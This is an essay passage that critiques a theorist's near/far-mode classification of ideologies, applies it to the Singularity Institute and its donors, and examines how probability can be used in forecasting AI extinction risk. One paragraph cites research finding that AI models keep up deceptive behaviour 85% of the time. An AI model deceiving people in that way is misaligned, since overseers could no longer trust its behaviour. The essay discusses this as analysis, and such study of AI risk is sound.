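The claim that engineers are prone to Monomaniacalism could supply the explanation missing from Diamond's remark about engineers and the Singularity fund drive. The Institute's supporters were almost all engineers, so by this reasoning they were probably Monomaniacalists. Diamond is not known to have connected the two claims, and the conclusion is shaky even if both are true. The few engineers who gave money to the Institute were an unusual group and may not share the general tendency.

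An engineer can save $20,000 out of a salary, so the donors Diamond mocked need not have been rich. But if great wealth draws engineers away from Monomaniacalism, the Institute should have had many engineers of modest means among its donors and few very rich ones. One of its largest backers was Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype. He and Edwin Evans matched other people's gifts dollar for dollar, and MIRI, as the Institute is now known, reported that this turned $125,000 into $250,000 for its work in 2011. Diamond said only that such people were unlikely, so a single exception doesn't refute him, but his account fails to explain one of the Institute's most important donors.

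In The Spectator's *Why engineers beat lawyers*, the engineer Guru Madhavan generalizes about engineers in the opposite direction. He explains why engineering faculties have more conservatives and moderates than most of the university. Engineers, he says, are "peer-reviewed by reality". If a bridge falls down, its designer can't argue that it was a good bridge, and this is supposed to keep engineers away from all-embracing ideologies. The evidence is no better than Diamond's, but the mechanism is clearer. It also wouldn't protect engineers whose ideas can't yet be tested. In 2012 nobody had built a superintelligent machine, so an engineer could hold a mistaken theory of how to make one safe for years without seeing it fail.

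### Classifying the Institute

Diamond is not known to have assigned the Institute to any of his types. He came closest in the comments under his May 2012 essay, where a reader asked about transhumanism and about bioconservatism, which opposes using technology to alter human beings. Diamond warned that he didn't know much about either. He thought transhumanism has far-mode issues and "typically concrete" means, namely technical progress extrapolated into the future. An abstract issue with concrete means is Monomaniacalism, though he didn't use the word. He judged bioconservatism Managerialist overall. He considered its issues intermediate, because it looks to the future only to restrain people, and its means concrete if it proposes particular prohibitions.

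The Institute's type has to be worked out separately from that of transhumanism, even though many of its supporters were transhumanists. Diamond took technical progress to be the transhumanists' means, but the Institute mainly worried that such progress would go badly, and so saw it as a large part of the problem.

The Singularity Institute's public statements mostly suggest Monomaniacalism. In a fundraising document, the Institute said its purpose was to ensure that the effects of advanced machine intelligence are "beneficial for society", a highly abstract issue. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists research, education and conferences as its activities. *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) is even more concrete. It reports that the Institute had raised $70,000 toward a goal of $150,000, and that it planned to hold its annual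 Singularity Summit in San Francisco and transfer its rationality training to a separate organization.

Diamond's 2012 essay also implies that Monomaniacalists will be flexible about their means, and the Institute was. It issued a list of goals and "concrete actions" in August 2011, and a later note on MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) calls the plan obsolete and refers readers to new priorities for 2013. This is poor evidence of an ideology, however, because the Institute said in 2012 that it had achieved most of the plan's near-term goals, and any organization in that position would write a new plan.

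The Institute looks Utopian if the safe machine itself was its means. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design of a benevolent artificial mind. Nobody knew how to build such a mind, and as a remedy for the world's dangers it is hardly more concrete than a communist system. But the book deals with design features and cognitive architecture, which an engineer might call concrete.

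The Institute could even be classified under Managerialism. It wanted to prevent a catastrophe, which is a kind of restraint, and Diamond had said that restraint makes a movement's issues less far-mode. Applying his reasoning about bioconservatism to an organization that proposes particular precautions puts that organization in the same type as the Obama administration.

The answer therefore depends on which of the Institute's sentences one reads, and Diamond's own cases have the same problem. In his first essay the market is a concrete means because it runs on near-term calculations, which is partly why libertarians are Monomaniacalists. In his second, privatizing the functions of government is an abstract means, which makes the Tea Party Demagogist. A reader who tried to classify the conservative writer Russell Kirk first thought his view of political problems fairly abstract, then settled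 on Managerialism because Kirk trusted convention over theory. Diamond agreed with the second answer. This shows that two people can agree about a case, but they were discussing it together and Diamond had invented the scheme.

Diamond also chose all the examples, and he had political commitments. In another essay on Juridical Coherence, he defends Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall. He places the far left in one of the two types whose issues and means fit together, but groups Stalinism with the libertarians. He may be right about both, but someone with different politics could easily have classified the cases differently.

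Diamond proposed no test, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could remove the names from a few dozen party platforms and ask readers who don't know the theory to rate each platform's issues and means separately as near or far. Two readers guessing at random, with even odds on each rating, would assign a platform to the same type a quarter of the time, so real readers would have to agree much more often than that. If they did, researchers could then check whether movements in the mismatched types behave more erratically.

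Until somebody does this, calling the Institute Monomaniacalist adds nothing to the observation that it had a large aim and a small programme. A better question is whether the programme served the aim. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky, who later published the objections to the Institute described earlier, asks Tallinn whether it had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he had limited knowledge of its research, and that its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem.

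That is the answer one would expect from Diamond's Monomaniacalist of 2012, who cares strongly about the issue and is flexible about the means. It is also sensible. Tallinn had talked to AI developers and found that they weren't necessarily aware of the problem, and warning people of a danger they have overlooked can be worth paying for, even if the person warning them has no solution. But this gives a donor much more reason to fund the Institute's talks and conferences than its research.

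## Diamond on far-mode beliefs and probability

Diamond thought far mode had evolved to let people think about things that nobody can see, as they must to warn others of a danger that doesn't exist yet. In *Abstract construal is offline thinking*, he borrows the linguist Derek Bickerton's distinction between online thinking, which needs something present to set it off, and offline thinking, which can start without it. Once our ancestors had a word for the woolly mammoth, they could think about one that wasn't there. Syntax later let them combine words and so think about anything.

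Diamond equates near mode with online thinking and far mode with offline thinking. Some thinking is purely online, like scratching an itch, or purely offline, like metaphysics, but most mixes the two. He says this is why experiments seem to show a sliding scale. Every forecast, whether about superintelligent machines or next year's harvest, is partly offline because future events aren't present to prompt the thought.

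### What far mode is good for

Diamond's account competes with Hanson's theory that far mode evolved to manage the impression a person makes. Diamond objects that people mostly try to impress each other face to face, using near mode to respond to what they see and hear. If the two modes had evolved to keep practical knowledge from interfering with efforts to impress others, those efforts shouldn't depend so heavily on near mode.

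This objection is weaker than it looks. A politician who professes a love of liberty watches her audience in near mode, but the liberty she talks about is still an abstract ideal. Diamond himself later distinguished the practice of mathematics from its abstract content. The same distinction answers the objection to Hanson's theory, which requires only that the content be far.

Diamond has a better argument in *Cognitive Dissonance: The Glue of the Mind* (2017). He argues that professing ideals can impress others only if a person's abstract beliefs correspond substantially to concrete ones. If ideals never affected conduct, listeners would learn to ignore them. Hanson could accept this and still say that ideals affect conduct less than people pretend.

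Diamond also thought far mode was sometimes more accurate than near mode. In *The deeper solution to the mystery of moralism*, he makes this claim about "principles of integrity", such as the voter's competing duties described earlier. The claim doesn't carry over to forecasts, because a voter has had years of practice weighing his own commitments, while nobody has had any practice with superintelligent machines. Diamond also posted the essay on LessWrong, where it was poorly received. Readers there complained that he used terms in unfamiliar ways and ignored the view that free will is compatible with determinism. One reader's summary reversed the modes, assigning far mode to slow, conscious thought.

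By Diamond's own theory, a far-mode forecast is suspect only if nobody has tested it against concrete facts. Nobody can safely test a forecast of an AI takeover as a whole, but researchers can test parts of it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites evidence that AI models maintain deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but adds that experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond. The takeover forecast and the forecast that everything will be fine have therefore both been tested only a little.

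### Belief and opinion

Diamond distinguishes belief from opinion in a series of essays that includes *Pathologies of belief-opinion confusion* (2011) and *Why do we confuse belief and opinion?* (2013). In his account, an opinion is the conclusion a person reaches by their own thinking, while a belief is what they hold true after also considering what other people think, and is what they should act on.

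Diamond's example is the 1957 film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror holds out against eleven others and prevents a wrongful conviction. Suppose each of the eleven puts the chance of guilt at 95% and the holdout puts it at 40%. They have all heard the same evidence, and he has no reason to think himself a better judge, so his belief should be close to the average, about 90%. But if he told the others 90%, they would have little to discuss. By defending his 40%, he makes them look at the evidence again.

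An obvious reply is that the juror needs only one attitude, because a sensible jury would appoint somebody to argue the other side. Diamond answers that this doesn't explain why a real dissenter argues that side best. Perhaps the dissenter's advantage doesn't need a new theory, since a real dissenter has already found the arguments and cares whether they succeed.

Diamond thinks philosophers work in the same way. David Hume argued that nothing justifies our expectations about the future, but he ignored this conclusion in practical matters. In Diamond's view, Hume held his scepticism as an opinion while believing that causes are real, so he wasn't a hypocrite.

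A researcher who argues that AI will probably kill everyone but still pays into a pension can make the same defence. Her argument may express her opinion, but her belief may be much milder once she allows for all the informed people who disagree. On LessWrong, drethelin had complained that nothing forces such a person to check what she professes. Diamond could answer that other people check it, as the other jurors did.

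The defence fails when she uses the same figure to ask for a donation or a law, because she is then trying to control an outcome, which Diamond says people should do on the basis of belief. Her pension isn't conclusive evidence of what she believes. In a 2014 essay, Diamond defines belief as a propensity to take something into account when it is relevant to one's goals. If she thinks nothing she does will make a difference, she can believe in the danger and live as before.

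The opposite mistake is to form beliefs as though they were opinions, without allowing for what others think. Diamond calls people who do this fanatics. Some of the Institute's donors may have been fanatics in this sense. But a donor could have allowed for everyone who disagreed, arrived at a 5% chance of disaster, and decided that the risk justified donating $20,000.

Diamond classes belief as far-mode, because it incorporates the views of other people, who are psychologically distant, and opinion as near-mode. But people act on their beliefs, so a $20,000 donation is evidence against calling the donor's conviction far-mode in Hanson's sense, though not in Diamond's. Diamond's scheme is also hard to reconcile with his 2014 claim that abstract thinking evolved to make people good at deliberation, because he thinks deliberation relies on opinions, which he classes as near-mode.

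The distinction has a more practical use in reading surveys about AI risk. In a 2013 essay on investment markets, Diamond argues that investors judge a share largely by its past market performance, which already reflects other investors' judgments, so random movements grow into large swings. Experts who adjust their estimates toward published ones could produce the same effect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly warn that the published medians from a 2022 forecasting tournament may anchor later forecasts. If Diamond is right, a survey should ask experts for their opinions and let readers do the averaging.

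### How practice puts pressure on far-mode beliefs

In 2017 Diamond asked how far-mode beliefs ever change. He started from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In an experiment associated with Leon Festinger, people paid $1 to say something they didn't believe came to believe it more than people paid $20. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie and $1 isn't, so the people paid $1 were left with a conflict. Elliot Aronson thought the conflict was with their good opinion of themselves. Diamond objected that this would require people to think it more honourable to lie for a large sum than for a small one, whereas the law treats a fraud as worse the more the culprit gains.

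Diamond preferred a later account by Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues, in which thoughts conflict when they have opposed implications for action. To this he added that the conflict arises between abstract and concrete representations. Two abstract beliefs can contradict each other for years without causing discomfort. In *A Model of Persuasion* (2017), he writes that they conflict only insofar as they support opposed concrete opinions.

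Suppose a mother believes that AI will soon do all office work, and also that her son would make a good accountant. She may hold both beliefs without difficulty until the first bill for his training arrives, when she has to act and must give up one of them.

In *Epistemological implications of a reduction of theoretical implausibility to cognitive dissonance*, Diamond argues that the implausibility of a theory is the same discomfort as cognitive dissonance. Both are unpleasant, and both push people to change their far-mode beliefs and to seek some kind of coherence. People can also rank rival theories by how implausible they seem, just as they can rank thoughts by how much dissonance they cause.

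One objection to Diamond's view is that people notice contradictions between abstract ideas even when nothing practical is at stake. Diamond answers that analysing ideas is near-mode work, just as doing mathematics is. A person feels the contradiction to the extent that she works with the ideas. This suggests that somebody who writes papers about self-improving machines will feel inconsistencies in the ideas more than somebody who only reads the headlines. That would make her theory more consistent, but not necessarily true.

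Diamond acknowledges that dissonance is an unreliable guide to truth. If the mother pays the bill, the forecast about office work may start to seem implausible to her, though she has learned nothing about AI. An engineer who has just given $20,000 to the Institute is under pressure in the other direction. Diamond concludes that a scale of implausibility can't be a scale of rational belief. He rejects the Bayesian view that an implausible theory is one with a low probability before the evidence comes in.

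Diamond argues that probability belongs to near mode, where people fit observations to a model of relative frequencies. You can count how often a coin lands heads, but nobody has explained what it would mean for Newtonian physics to be 70% probable. He concludes that theories can be more or less plausible but have no probability. He accepts that scientific theories are therefore more plausible than religious ones but not more probable, though he finds this counterintuitive.

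Diamond's account has a problem with combined claims. He says that "A and B" can never be more plausible than A alone, as the laws of probability require. But he also admits that people often find the combination more compelling, as a reader might with the earlier story about the engineers and the bank clerk. If plausibility is only a feeling, these people have made no mistake. To call their judgment a fallacy, as he does, Diamond needs a standard other than the feeling, and probability is the obvious one.

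### The election forecast

Diamond illustrates his argument with the 2016 American presidential election. Pollsters gave each candidate a probability of winning by sampling voters and generalizing, which he regards as near-mode work. Their results depended on far-mode assumptions, such as that people answer polls honestly. Donald Trump won, and Diamond suggests that dishonest answers were, or at least might have been, the main reason the polls were wrong. He argues that there is no probability the pollsters should have given to account for the possibility that their model was false. They could have added more information to the model, but they couldn't have adjusted its result for that possibility.

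Most people would try to adjust it anyway. Suppose a model gives a candidate an 85% chance. You trust the model at 80%, and if it is unsound you have no idea who will win, so you would say 50%. Your estimate is then

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.78

Diamond objects to the 80% because he thinks it measures nothing, whereas the 85% summarizes a calculation about samples of voters. He says you can adjust a forecast by intuition, but there is "nothing appropriate for an intuition to be about".

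The Bayesian reply is that the 80% is about how often models like this one turn out to be sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recommend the formula above for estimating the chance of rare disasters. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand if the report is flawed, the overall estimate is just over one in a million. They also cite evidence about how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and another found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

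Scott Alexander makes the same argument for the rationalists in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion. Even with no other evidence, he would be much less confident than that, because people write faulty models and programs far more often than once in a billion times. He says the correction goes toward 50% because you would have started there without good information, and a flaw in the model weakens your reason for having moved.

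The actual forecasts of 2016 also count against Diamond, who says that the pollsters substantially agreed. Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) describes two election models. One gave Hillary Clinton a 98% or 99% chance of winning, and the other gave Trump about 30%. They differed mainly over how uncertain the result was. Forecasters can estimate that uncertainty by checking how far polls missed in past elections, whatever the cause. Whether people answer pollsters honestly is also an ordinary question of fact, and much easier to investigate than whether Newtonian physics is true.

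Bayesians have a partial answer even in Newton's case. Ord and his colleagues ask whether a theory is adequate, or accurate enough for the purpose, rather than whether it is correct. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating the orbits of electrons. An engineer can estimate the probability that a theory will be accurate enough for her bridge without estimating the probability that it is true.

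Diamond still has a point about where this ends, because you have to stop adjusting for doubt somewhere and no formula determines where. Ord and colleagues concede in a footnote that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take a further argument. In the election example, you might trust the calculation that produced 78% at only 90%, which brings the estimate to about 75%. Each further doubt multiplies the estimate's distance from 50% by your level of trust. If the doubts shrink quickly enough, the estimate settles above 50%. If you never trust any step at more than 90%, it keeps falling toward 50%.

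But you still have to make decisions even if you refuse to give a number. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if the candidate wins. The ticket is worth buying if the probability of a win is 85%, which makes it worth $85, but not if the probability is 78%, which makes it worth $78. Diamond would have to buy it or turn it down. He could consistently say that his choice reveals only how he is disposed to act, and not a rational degree of belief, but then he has no advice for anyone deciding whether to buy the ticket.

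### What this would mean for AI risk

Diamond is not known to have applied this argument to AI, so what follows is an inference from his essays. The argument allows probabilities for some future events, since he accepts pollsters' probabilities as long as they stay within the model. But an AI catastrophe has no comparable record of past cases. Any probability for it depends on theories about the AI's goals and abilities, and Diamond denies that theories have probabilities.

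If Diamond is right, one common argument for working on AI risk fails. According to that argument, even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so preventing it deserves a great deal of money. The 80 million is calculated from the 1%, so it is meaningless if the 1% doesn't measure anything.

The usual answer to that argument also fails. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A sceptic can't dismiss the first figure as meaningless and then use the second to call extinction improbable. He can say that extinction seems implausible, but in Diamond's theory he is only reporting his discomfort with the idea.

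Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position with a less drastic argument. They argue that there is neither a suitable set of past cases nor a reliable theory for estimating AI risk, and that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. They object specifically to basing public policy on the estimates. They also argue that forecasters probably overestimate the risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Diamond couldn't say this, because an estimate can be too high only if there is a correct value to compare it with.

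The Bayesian view also gives confident sceptics reason to raise their estimates. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 2% risk of catastrophe if it is, the risk comes to about one in a thousand. The same reasoning lowers the estimate of someone nearly certain of disaster.

Lohn proposes a compromise that keeps the numbers but doesn't force them to add up to a probability. He uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence for a claim and "Plausibility" for what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it, so neither word means what it does in Diamond. In the election example, he counts the 20% distrust of the model as ignorance, which gives the candidate's victory a Belief of 0.68 and a Plausibility of 0.88. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives the earlier 78%.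 The method still needs the 80% trust in the model, so it wouldn't satisfy Diamond, but it shows how much of an estimate rests on evidence.

Lohn shows that a 25% probability of extinction from AI is compatible with a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.25 each, which would mean that the expert has strong evidence against extinction. It is also compatible with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, in which case the expert would know almost nothing either way. He thinks Plausibility figures that high might lead governments to act more aggressively. A critic who persuades a government to stop using probabilities could therefore end up with stricter rules on AI than one who argues that the probability is low.
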